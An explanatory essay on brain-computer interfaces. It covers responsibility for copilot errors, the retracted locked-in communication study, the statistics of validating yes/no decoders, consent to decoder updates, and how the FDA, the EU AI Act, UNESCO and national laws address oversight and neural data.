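In *Man, machine and in between* (2009), Jens Clausen compares BCIs to other dangerous and unpredictable tools, such as cars and guns, and doubts that responsibility will be much harder to assign. On this view, the woman is responsible because she knew that the arm made mistakes and chose to use it near a visitor. This argument is good if she could have moved the tea or stopped the arm, but much weaker if she couldn't. A driver can brake, but a user of the Pittsburgh arm could barely steer it once the hand reached the object. She may also have no other way to pick up a glass, so asking her not to use a risky tool demands far more of her than of most drivers.

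David Vladeck argues in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that makers of driverless cars should pay for accidents nobody can explain, even without proof of fault. The same reasoning could apply to BCIs, since the company designs the copilot and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. A clinic that sets the thresholds or skips a recalibration may also be at fault. The main difficulty is that a BCI, unlike a driverless car, has someone steering it. A user who deliberately knocked over a cup of tea could blame the decoder, and the company might be unable to prove otherwise. Making the company pay would also compensate the injured person without establishing whether anyone did wrong.

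One position divides responsibility by degree of control. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu come close to it in *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020). They would treat most BCI actions like ordinary actions, but allow for limits on how well users can control the device and foresee what it will do. One could then assign the remaining responsibility to whoever controlled the rest of the action. But control is hard to measure. If the copilot supplied 75% of the arm's velocity, it doesn't follow that its maker deserves 75% of the blame, because the user might have made the whole decision with one small signal, or the copilot might have caused the whole accident with a slight nudge.

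Sharing responsibility still seems the most plausible approach, provided that each party's share depends on whether they could have foreseen and prevented the harm, rather than on how much of the arm's velocity came from the user or the copilot. In the tea example, the shares would depend on whether the woman saw the arm drifting and had a working way to stop it, and on whether the company had tested the copilot near hot drinks.

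The user's own account of who chose a path should carry limited weight. She might sincerely say "I did it" about a path the copilot chose, or "that wasn't me" about one she steered. A log of the decoded commands, the copilot's contribution and any attempts to stop would be better evidence, though it wouldn't record what she meant to do.

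## Checking answers from people who cannot reply in any other way

A user can be mistaken about who caused an action, but other people can at least ask her. A person in the completely locked-in state may be conscious but has no reliable movement left, even of the eyes, so she has no other way to confirm that a decoded answer was right. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024) points out that such complete paralysis prevents doctors from detecting consciousness at all.

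Most people described as locked in can still move some part of their body, as the woman in Utrecht could move the corner of her mouth. People with ALS who live for years on a ventilator can eventually lose even this remaining movement.

### Four patients and a retraction

Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, reported yes-or-no communication with four people with advanced ALS, two of whom were completely locked in and two of whom were entering that state. The system measured changes in blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light, and software sorted these changes into "yes" and "no".

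The team asked personal questions with known answers, then open questions that only the patients could answer. The answers to the open questions were overwhelmingly positive, according to the journal's publisher, PLOS. Niels Birbaumer, the senior researcher, hoped that more patients would "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator. The decoded answers could therefore influence people who had never used the system.

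In 2018, Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at Birbaumer's university in Tübingen, alleged misconduct. He then published a reanalysis, *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). In a commentary in the same journal, *Thought-based interaction* (2019), Scherer asked how the same data and methods could lead to different results.

The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, announced its findings in September 2019. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct*, the researchers had:

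- not filmed all the examinations, although the paper said they had
- analysed some patients' data only in summary form, which made the data look deeper than they were
- left out many data from all the patients without making this clear.

The foundation barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* reports that a separate university investigation listed selective data collection, missing data and undisclosed analysis scripts among its concerns.

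The journal retracted the paper that December. Its notice, *Retraction* (2019), cites the misconduct findings as the reason and states that the authors refused to sign because they stood by their data, analyses and conclusions. The journal also retracted their published reply to Spüler and gave the same explanation in a second notice, also titled *Retraction* (2019). Several scientists publicly supported the two researchers.

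Birbaumer sued the German Research Foundation (DFG), and they settled in 2022. The sanctions ended early, on 1 January 2023, and both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures. The court made no final finding on the misconduct, and each side kept its opinion. Birbaumer told a reporter "We won the case", which the DFG said was untrue.

Neither the foundation nor the journal ruled on whether the four patients had communicated. The patients may have done so, but the 2017 paper is no longer good evidence for it.

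### Twenty questions with known answers

The usual way to validate a yes-or-no decoder is to ask questions whose answers the family knows, such as "Is your son called Paul?" Guessing by coin toss would get 15 or more of 20 such questions right about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. A score of 15 is therefore reasonable evidence that the decoder has detected some signal.

A score of 15 out of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the decoder's true accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. Shorter tests are even less informative. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* describes a brain-scanning study in which an unresponsive patient imagined playing tennis for "yes" and walking around his house for "no", and got five of six questions about his life right. If every question has to produce a yes or a no, random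 guessing would get at least five right 11% of the time.

The 2% also applies only to a single test planned in advance. If researchers run ten sessions with a decoder that performs at chance, the probability that at least one session reaches 15 is 19%. A paper that reported only that session would look convincing, which is why the missing data in the 2017 study matter so much.

Half of the questions should have "no" as the correct answer, in random order, because a decoder that always outputs "yes" would pass a test where 15 of the 20 correct answers are "yes". The person running the software shouldn't know the answers, since they might restart a trial that seems to be going wrong.

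The decoder also has to work on live questions. In *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) tested two men with end-stage ALS who had lost all communication. During EEG, the men heard a voice saying "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and had to attend to the answer they wanted to give. The decoder scored above chance on the calibration data, but on live questions it was at chance for both men because it had learned accidental features of the calibration recordings.

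### Spelling with a tone

Chaudhary and Birbaumer's second study, *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), used an implant. It describes a man in his thirties with ALS who had lost the ability to use an eye tracker in 2017. His family then read his eye movements by sight, and later a computer detected them electrically, until that failed too in February 2019. A month later, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes in his motor cortex.

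For almost three months, the team could not find a signal he could use to answer. They asked him questions with known answers and told him to respond with his eyes, as he used to, but the electrodes picked up no usable difference between "yes" and "no". His attempts to move his hand, tongue and feet gave no consistent signal either.

On day 86 the team stopped looking for a natural signal and let him learn to control one:

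1. The software turned the firing rate from one or a few electrodes into a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, updated four times a second.
2. He heard a high or low target tone and tried to match it. He could shift the tone on the first day and first matched a target on day 98.
3. A high tone then came to mean "yes" and a low one "no". A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he accepted or rejected each.

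*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, a later paper on his training, adds that he had to confirm each selection by making it again.

He was free spelling by day 107. He asked for his head to be raised, for goulash soup and for an album by the band Tool, and told his four-year-old son that he loved him. At his average of about one character a minute, the 20-character message "kop?f immerlqz gerad" ("head always straight") would have taken nearly 20 minutes.

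#### How good is the evidence?

On the first three days with the speller, he correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's. After that, the team mostly used the tone task as a check, and usually let him spell once he had matched 80% of the targets. In the blocks before spelling, he matched 86.6% of 5,700 targets.

| Days between day 106 and day 462 | Number |
|---|---|
| Spelling produced intelligible text | 44 |
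| Spelling produced no intelligible text | 63 |
| He didn't pass the tone task, so the team didn't try the speller | 28 |

The speller therefore gave usable text on 41% of the days he tried it. Three of the paper's authors, including Chaudhary, judged what was intelligible. They accepted misspelled or incomplete words if the family or an experimenter could agree on the meaning, so the readers' hopes could have influenced the result.

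Even so, spelled text is much harder to produce by accident than a "yes". A random yes or no looks the same as a real one, but random choices among some 30 letters and commands almost never produce a request for goulash soup. Leaving his misspellings in the text helps, because a language model that corrected them could also make a sentence out of noise. It would be worth asking outsiders to rate the text, mixed with output from a speller running on scrambled brain signals.

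The neurologist Seward Rutkove accepted that the implant worked but questioned how practical it was, given its cost and the few people it would suit. Three years later, Gobert and colleagues wrote that BCIs had not been proven useful in the completely locked-in state. It is also slightly uncertain whether this man was in that state. When Chaudhary and colleagues averaged his eye movements over tens of trials, they still found a difference between "yes" and "no". The difference was too faint for him to use to communicate, and they concede that more sensitive measurements might reveal some voluntary control.

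There is at least one other reported case. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS over 27 months as they used an EEG system with flickering lights. One of them became completely locked in during that time and could still answer yes-or-no questions with the system.

### What a failed test means

The two men Gobert and colleagues tested may no longer have been conscious. Three months after his last communication, one of them still showed a brain response when asked to count certain tones, but the response was gone at about a year. Scans of both men showed brain shrinkage and very low energy use throughout the cortex, and their sleep and waking patterns were abnormal. The team suggests that ALS can end in a gradual loss of consciousness, in which case no decoder would have helped.

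This is plausible for these two, but a failed BCI test adds little evidence for it. The team had earlier tried a similar listening system on people known to be conscious, and one of 18 healthy volunteers and all three people locked in by a brainstem injury failed to control it above chance. Gobert and colleagues accept that they can't firmly prove an absence of awareness, so they relied on several kinds of test.

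### Patients who seem to be in a coma

The same problem affects people with recent brain injuries in intensive care. Up to one in four patients who don't respond at the bedside may show deliberate brain activity when asked to do something, according to *Can she hear me?* (2026).

In October 2026 Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University reported the first results from a closed-loop system for such patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) announced the study, published in *Brain*. The team tested 41 patients a few days after they arrived at hospital. Patients heard a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands. Software analysed their EEG in real time, changed the tone, and congratulated them when they reached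 the target.

*BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reports that about one in three patients controlled the tone after a short training period. This group included every patient in whom a separate examination had detected hidden responses. Patients who controlled the tone also recovered more often, according to *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026). That suggests the test detects something real, though a less damaged brain could produce both a clearer EEG and a better recovery. The patients haven't answered questions with the system yet, and Claassen calls it a first step.

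A system like this needs a known false-positive rate. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt ten published EEG methods for detecting responses to commands and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no command, so every positive result was false. Three of the methods gave positive results for 14% to 23% of 974 patients, and for 12% to 27% of a separate group in a coma after cardiac arrest. With one method, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

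The method from Claassen's 2019 study produced fewer false positives, at 6.9% in one group and 3.4% in another. That study found signs of hidden consciousness in 15% of unresponsive patients. If the same false-positive rates applied there, roughly 3 to 6 of every 15 positive results would be wrong. This is only a rough guide because the patients differed. The new tone system uses live feedback, which the older method lacked.

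One of the three worst results came from a rebuilt version of the rule for entering BCI training in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), a study in which patients were later asked yes-or-no questions. The rebuilt rule classed 22% of patients as positive, but only 2.3% when a positive result also had to pass the study's own comparison with chance. The rebuilt rule differs from the original in several ways, so the 22% shouldn't be read as the share of false results in that study.

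### Asking the same question three times

Repeating a question can make a mediocre decoder more useful. If each answer is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25), and the majority of five is right 90% of the time.

Suppose instead that the decoder is perfect on half of all days and guesses on the other half, perhaps because the patient is drowsy. Its overall accuracy is still 75%. Asking three times on the same day doesn't improve on this, because the answers are either all correct or all guesses, so the majority is still right only 75% of the time. Asking on three separate days brings the majority's accuracy back to 84%, if good and bad days fall at random.

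Mixing in questions with known answers helps more. In this example, a guessing decoder would get ten out of ten right on only about one day in a thousand, so the family could ignore the answers from any day without a perfect score and trust those from the other days. Asking opposite versions of the same question ("Do you want the window open?" and "Do you want it shut?") would also expose a decoder that always answers "yes".

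Real signals are less clear-cut. The implanted man's firing rates changed within a day, and the team had to keep recalibrating. His score on the tone task correlated only weakly (0.28) with whether the spelling that followed made sense. If matching tones predicts so little about spelling, even though both use the same signal, a good score on family names can't guarantee that the answer to a harder question is correct.

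### From a son's name to the wish to live

A known-answer test may measure recognition rather than answering. A person's brain could respond differently to their son's name than to a wrong name, even if they aren't trying to reply. A decoder trained on this difference would pass the test, but "Do you want to stay on the ventilator?" has no familiar right answer to recognise. The question might also cause distress, which could change heart rate and blood flow and so affect a decoder that measures blood oxygen. No study cited here tests either possibility. Recognition is less likely to explain the results when a person deliberately controls a tone.

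Someone can remember a child's name without understanding a treatment well enough to weigh it up, and *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* questions whether decoded responses from patients who cannot reply in any other way show the abilities that a real decision requires. A yes-or-no system also can't output "only if the pain gets worse" or "I don't understand". The person asking chooses the question, and the patient can't object to its wording.

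The remaining error rate also matters more. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they want to continue life support, 900 of them do, and the majority of three answers is right 84% of the time. The decoder would output "no" for 84 of the 100 who want to stop and for 144 of the 900 who want to continue. Almost two thirds of the apparent requests to stop would be mistakes, and acting on them would be irreversible.

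If the decoder wrongly indicates that the man wants his head raised, the mistake is easy to undo, so families and doctors can reasonably act on requests like that even when the decoder is unreliable.

For decisions about life support, Gobert and colleagues recommend that people with ALS write precise instructions while they can still communicate, including what should happen if they lose consciousness. These instructions don't depend on a decoder, but a person who is still conscious may have changed their mind since writing them. Three decoded answers of "no" would justify further investigation but not switching off a ventilator. If a man spelled out on several days that he wanted ventilation to stop, and gave reasons his family recognised as his, it would be much harder to justify ignoring him.

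## What users consent to and who oversees the decoder

People with ALS can use written instructions to settle some medical questions before they depend on a decoder. They also have to decide what the BCI itself may do, and signing once at the start of a trial isn't enough because the software keeps changing afterward.

### Layers of consent

A BCI user may agree to at least six things:

| What the user agrees to | A question it raises | When it comes up |
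|---|---|---|
| The implant or headset | Is better control worth brain surgery? | At the start, and again at removal |
| Recording | May the system store my brain activity while I rest? | All the time |
| Reuse of the recordings | May the company train other people's decoders on mine? | With each new use |
| Decoder updates | May the software refit itself without telling me? | As often as every few minutes |
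| The copilot's powers | May it finish a grasp, or send a message? | With each new feature |
| A single action | Should it send this message now? | Many times a day |

Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the others. A woman might want the implant but refuse to let the company train other people's decoders on her recordings. She might also want a copilot that steadies her cursor but not one that answers her mail.

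Trial consent forms are most likely to cover the implant and the recording. US regulations require a form to describe the procedures, the foreseeable risks, and how far the records will stay confidential. In federally funded research, researchers must also tell participants whether they may reuse their data in later studies, with names removed, without asking again. The required items don't specifically include decoder updates or AI assistance. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs adds only that consent forms should use words an average patient understands and shouldn't lead people to overestimate their chance of benefiting.

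It is hard to check whether particular trials go further. The US government requires researchers to publish a consent form only for trials it funds or conducts, and only after recruitment has closed, so companies can generally keep theirs private.

Even a complete consent form would describe an experience that the person signing it hasn't had. One participant in earlier neurotechnology research, quoted in *Asking questions that matter* (2022), recalled understanding "as much as I was going to understand without being a part of it". The paper lists privacy, responsibility and trust among the issues that consent discussions tend to miss or that participants don't fully appreciate beforehand.

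Van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, recommend repeating the consent conversation throughout a study. Researchers would check what participants still understand and plan some points for renewing consent in advance, such as after screening. Other occasions for renewing consent are harder to predict, such as when a care partner leaves or the participant's mental state changes.

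A new copilot feature would be a sensible addition to that list, as would any decoder update that changes which actions the system can take. Asking the user before every routine refit would be unworkable, since T5's decoder was refitted after each four-minute block in the live recalibration test.

Software can also give users direct control over some of these agreements. T15's privacy mode lets him refuse recording at any moment and still use the decoder.

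### Consent given once or for every action

With standing consent, a user agrees once to a class of actions, and the copilot then acts without further approval. For example, a woman might allow the copilot in her mail program to send one-line replies to her family whenever it is at least 95% confident. The alternative is to approve each message.

Standing consent is normal for people who can use their hands. They set up automatic bank payments, and nobody makes them confirm every word they speak. Requiring a disabled person to approve every action could treat her as less competent than others, and it would take her more time because she answers more slowly. Some actions are also too small and frequent to approve one by one, such as the corrections a cursor copilot makes many times a second.

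But someone who sets up a bank payment usually knows who will be paid and how much, whereas the woman doesn't know what the next reply will contain. If the copilot sends 20 replies a day at exactly 95% confidence, and its confidence is accurate, on average one a day will be wrong. She may have accepted "95%" without realising it meant about 365 wrong messages a year.

A defender of standing consent can answer that, with better information, she could have decided for herself. If the settings screen had told her to expect one wrong message a day, she might have accepted that for messages about dinner.

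This is a good answer for mistakes she can foresee and correct. It works less well for the angry draft to her brother, because an average error rate wouldn't have warned her about that message. Updates create a similar problem. A new version might get three messages in 100 wrong instead of five, but make mistakes she never agreed to, such as writing to people the old version didn't write to.

The confirmation rule suggests that the user should give standing consent for actions she can easily undo and approve others separately. The standing consent should name the kinds of action it covers and the people they may affect, and it should expire when an update changes the copilot's behaviour. A "stop" should also override it.

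### When the decoder carries the answer

Someone who can still move her eyes can answer questions about the decoder without using it. The FDA's suggested entry criteria for implant trials include being able to sign a consent form and to communicate by speech or typing, although sponsors can justify different criteria. Participants therefore rarely need the implant to give their first consent.

If disease takes away a user's other means of communication, her later consent may depend on the decoder. When the team then asks to install a new version, the current version produces the answer.

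Suppose this decoder outputs "yes" 90% of the time when she means yes, but also 30% of the time when she means no. A single "yes" is three times as likely if she wants the update as if she doesn't. A second "yes" to the same question raises the ratio to nine, if the errors are independent.

The team would learn more by reversing the second question: "Do you want to keep the old version?" Agreement to the update is now a "yes" followed by a "no":

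- If she wants the update, the chance of this pair is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.
- If she doesn't, it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

The ratio is now 21 to 1, because a decoder that leans towards "yes" helps the update on the first question and counts against it on the second.

In *Mind the gap*, Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues (2025) suggest varying the wording of questions for people who communicate with assistance. They warn that a caregiver who interprets a participant's answers may influence them, and that a participant may agree to a study in the hope of becoming less of a burden. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend considering the care partner's consent separately, which at least makes it easier to distinguish the participant's wishes from the care partner's.

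Asking the user more questions through the decoder can't completely remove the circularity of relying on it for her answers. The team should therefore ask some questions in advance, while she can still answer another way, such as whether it may install new versions of the decoder and whether it may keep recalibrating the decoder if she can no longer reply.

Freezing the decoder also carries a risk, because it may become unusable. If the user's answer is unclear, the team could reasonably continue the routine recalibration she agreed to earlier, but it shouldn't expand what the copilot can do.

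### What an overseer needs to see

A doctor can look at an X-ray and disagree with software that reports a fracture. Nobody can look at the firing rates from hundreds of channels and see the word "kefir". Oversight of a decoder therefore needs tools that let people check it indirectly:

| Tool | What it helps to check | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logs of neural evidence and prior | Whether the brain signal or the software decided an output | Zhang and Liu separated the scores in offline experiments |
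| Confidence display | Which outputs need a closer look | Many systems compute confidence; T15's correction screen offers alternative sentences |
| Drift alarm | Whether neural activity has moved away from a reference | Pun and colleagues tested a score on recordings from two men |
| Scheduled tests | The current error rate | Chaudhary and colleagues used a tone task before spelling sessions |
| Control of the copilot's share | How much the user can do without help | Downey and colleagues suggested an on-off switch; the UCLA cursor used fixed weights |

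T15's home system, the best-documented example of long-term use, gives him several controls over recording, speech detection and clicks. There is much less published evidence of tools for auditing the decoder's inferences, though companies may have such tools internally.

#### A log for one wrong word

A useful log entry for the man who asked for kefir would record the neural odds, the language model's odds and the combined odds separately. A clinician who saw only the combined odds might conclude that the decoder had confidently read "coffee" from his neural signals. With all three, the clinician could see that the language model had outweighed the neural signal.

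The entry should also include the decoder version, the language model's weight, the copilot's share of any movement and the user's correction. These details would help answer the question of "who said what", which He and colleagues raise about language models in speech BCIs.

Detailed logs conflict with privacy, but if a user stops the system from saving data, nobody can later reconstruct a mistake from that period. One compromise is to keep the decoder's scores for a few days on a device the user controls and delete the raw brain recordings. The scores can still reveal private words, so the user should be able to delete them too.

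#### How much testing is enough?

A short test can miss a serious decline in a decoder's accuracy. Suppose a decoder is normally right 95% of the time and drops to 85%. The user copies 20 known items each week, and the software raises an alarm if three or more are wrong. This test would have only about a 60% chance of catching the decline in any one week, and would give a false alarm in about 7.5% of weeks when accuracy had not changed.

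A 100-item test with an alarm at ten errors would catch the decline about 94% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time. At three seconds per item, it would take five minutes, about as long as T15 already spends on calibration each morning. If a calibration exercise has known answers, the software could score the existing decoder on it before refitting, so the test would take no extra time.

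The test should also run with the language model or copilot off, so that their help doesn't hide drift.

Lowering the copilot's share of control is useful only if the user can still do something without the copilot. The paralysed man in the UCLA study completed none of the simpler arm trials unaided, so setting that share to zero would have prevented the copilot's mistakes but left him unable to move the blocks. People in his position need intermediate settings, such as one that lets the copilot steer but not grasp.

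#### Who does the checking?

In US trials, an institutional review board, the committee that protects research participants, must review the study at least once a year. Wilkins and colleagues point out that these boards see few BCI studies and often have to relearn the technology for each one. The boards may also struggle to find experts in brain implants or computer security.

A yearly review is suitable for deciding whether a trial should continue, but too slow for overseeing a decoder that changes every day. When T15's background recalibration had a serious bug, the research team had to find and fix it. Someone on each study team should have the explicit job of reviewing alarms and test results, and the user should know who that is.

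### What the FDA reviews

The FDA's BCI guidance covers implants that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputation, but not headsets. It is non-binding and presents the agency's initial thinking, though the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still lists it.

Developers should describe their algorithms' inputs and outputs, list every alert the user can receive, and analyse hazards, including those that algorithm updates introduce. They should also show that the failure of one component won't create an unacceptable risk. The FDA wants studies in realistic home settings, with training for caregivers, and recommends following participants for at least a year.

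These recommendations cover machine-completed actions mainly as a matter of device safety. For example, the hazard analysis should include the risk that a robot arm might knock over hot tea. The advice on human factors is more relevant to inferred intent because it covers harm that can occur even when a device works to specification, such as when a user misunderstands what it is showing her. This could include a copilot sending a draft she only wanted to read. But the guidance doesn't set a separate standard for whether she endorses the action.

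#### Updates approved in advance

For AI devices on the market, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe:

1. what the manufacturer will change
2. how it will develop, test and release each change
3. what benefits and risks the changes could bring.

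If a later update follows the approved plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, agency staff said a plan should state whether updates are automatic and whether they apply to every device or only some. They suggested clear limits on what automatic updates may change. They also recommended that a device's labelling describe the updates, its current performance and how users will learn about changes.

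One example was software that highlights possible cancers. The plan let the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, as long as its accuracy didn't fall below set levels. Using it with a different dose of the imaging drug was outside the plan and needed a new submission.

A BCI maker could similarly propose daily recalibration, provided the error rate on known sentences stays below a limit. The limit would also need to cover names and unusual words the user uses, such as "kefir". Letting the copilot make payments would be much harder to fit into such a plan.

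These plans are optional and are part of applications to sell a device, so they don't cover implants still in trials. During trials, researchers must submit changes to the study protocol to the FDA, according to Wilkins and colleagues.

Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI. The generative AI guidance could matter for speech BCIs that use language models.

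#### Software outside the implant

In August 2026, the FDA allowed participants in the Paradromics trial to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device, according to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026). This gives people more freedom to use an implant in daily life.

A decoded click can also reach software the implant's maker didn't write. If the copilot that sends the angry email is part of an ordinary mail program, regulators reviewing the implant may never examine it. The BCI could mark its clicks as less certain than a mouse's, and mail programs could respond by asking for confirmation before sending. This would reduce the risk without requiring the FDA to approve every mail program.

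### Europe's oversight duty starts in 2028

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with human control of machines. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop the system. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify separate records of neural evidence and priors.

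AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as a brain implant does. The duties on high-risk AI don't apply to such products yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for the duties to apply to AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law.

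The rules may change again before then. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can now limit AI Act requirements where product law already has similar requirements. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make medical-device law the main framework.

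Article 14 clearly covers actions the machine completes, since an overseer must be able to stop an arm heading for the wrong object. It is harder to apply to inferred intent. A clinician can understand the output "coffee" without knowing whether the user meant it. The user knows, but may have no quick way to intervene.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people. This duty doesn't apply to someone using a system for private purposes. A woman using her implant at home would still benefit from the design requirements, but she might have no appointed overseer unless her clinic took on the role.

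### UNESCO and laws on neural data

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*), but it gives governments a model for their own laws.

According to UNESCO's summary, governments should protect neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements or heart rate. They should require explicit opt-in consent or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. These protections would also cover non-neural data used to infer a user's intent.

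The Recommendation is less specific about actions that a machine completes. The summary recommends that governments address the ethical questions that "closed-loop environments" raise in consumer products, but it gives no rule for when a machine must get the user's approval before acting. Dafna Feinholz, who leads UNESCO's bioethics work, told UN News (2025) that "humans have to be in the loop" and called for transparency and redress. A BCI user is always in the loop in the sense that her brain supplies the signal, but she may not be able to control the result.

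US states have taken different approaches to neural data:

- **Colorado** added it to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process in 2024, but only when they use it, or intend to use it, to identify someone.
- **California** also acted in 2024. Its law lets consumers limit some uses of neural data, without generally requiring companies to obtain consent first.
- **Montana** extended its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology in 2025.
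- **Connecticut** passed a law in 2025 that covers data from the central nervous system but not from nerves elsewhere in the body.

These laws matter most for consumer headsets, because California and Colorado exempt much of the data collected in regulated medical research, where other rules apply. The laws also cover only what companies do with data. They can restrict the sale of the brain recording behind the word "coffee", but they don't cover whether a language model may choose that word for someone.

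Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The amendment's wording is broad enough that a court might apply it to inferred intent. However, the Emotiv case concerned stored data and a product's entry to the market, so it offers little guidance on a copilot that infers the wrong intent.

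#### Do people need new rights?

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), including a right to mental privacy and a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Supporters of such "neurorights" argue that earlier lawmakers didn't anticipate machines that could draw conclusions directly from brain activity.

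In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Christoph Bublitz rejects the campaign for new rights. He argues that it gives the brain a special status without good reason, and that adding new rights can weaken the existing system. Courts and scholars could instead develop established rights such as freedom of thought. Joseph Fins calls Chile's reform vague and premature in a 2022 article on its unintended consequences. He worries that a focus on protecting people from neurotechnology could hold back research that would help patients with severe brain injuries communicate.

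The critics have a strong case on assistive BCIs. T15 wants a machine to decode his brain activity, and a right to be left alone does little to ensure that it does so correctly. He benefits more from specific duties, such as providing a working stop control and notifying him of updates. The UNESCO approach also supports Bublitz's point about special status, because eye movements can reveal private states without any brain recording.

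But a right against unwanted decoding still matters to him when he is thinking privately, and Girardi's case shows that constitutional protection can have practical effects. Countries could keep a broad right to cover abuses that lawmakers didn't foresee and still write detailed rules for assistive devices.

### China's rules

In March 2026, China's regulator approved Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity system, which Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes as the world's first invasive BCI cleared for clinical use. Questions about updates and support in China now concern patients as well as trial participants.

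Device approval mainly covers safety and effectiveness. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires specific consent for processing sensitive information, including health data. Neither directly settles whether a user endorsed an action that software completed.

National ethics guidelines for BCI research, issued in 2024, advise against BCIs that replace or seriously weaken human decision-making, at least until the technology clearly exceeds human ability and has public support. That principle could apply to a copilot that decides to send a message. But the guidelines are meant for researchers, and they don't define how much help would seriously weaken someone's decision-making. A copilot that steadies a hand might make a paralysed person better able to act on her own decisions.

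### When the trial or the company ends

A user who consents to every update may still lose the system if nobody maintains it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes a woman with epilepsy whose implant recorded her brain activity and warned her of seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself. The company behind the trial ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device even though she wanted to keep it.

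Wilkins and colleagues report that practice varies widely when a BCI trial ends. A participant may be able to keep using the implant, leave it in place switched off, or have it removed. Removal requires more surgery, while an inactive implant can move or prevent a safe MRI scan.

Ethics committees can ask about this before a trial starts. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch committees, found that they discussed post-trial arrangements for both BCI studies in its sample. Their points included telling participants clearly that the team would remove the device when the trial ended. One committee also wanted participants to have free continued access if they wished. A protocol has to reconcile those two requests, because a participant who expects removal may change her mind once the implant is her best way to speak.

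The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, calls for sponsors and researchers to arrange care in advance for participants who still need a beneficial treatment after a trial. An ethics committee must approve any exceptions. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also recommend a named contact for anyone whose implant stays in.

Continued access to a BCI depends on software support as well as leaving the hardware in place. The decoder needs recalibration, and some systems may rely on a language model that another company can change or withdraw. A promise of support should state how long it lasts, who pays, and whether another team may obtain the software and the user's decoder if the company closes. It should also specify what happens to the user's recordings.

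A year of follow-up is too short to show how often people lose this support, since some, like the woman in Utrecht, use an implant for much longer. Xing, Zhang and Tu propose a safety framework that covers the period from before surgery to the end of use and accounts for the loss of functions people depend on. The framework still needs testing at several centres, with advice from users and caregivers.
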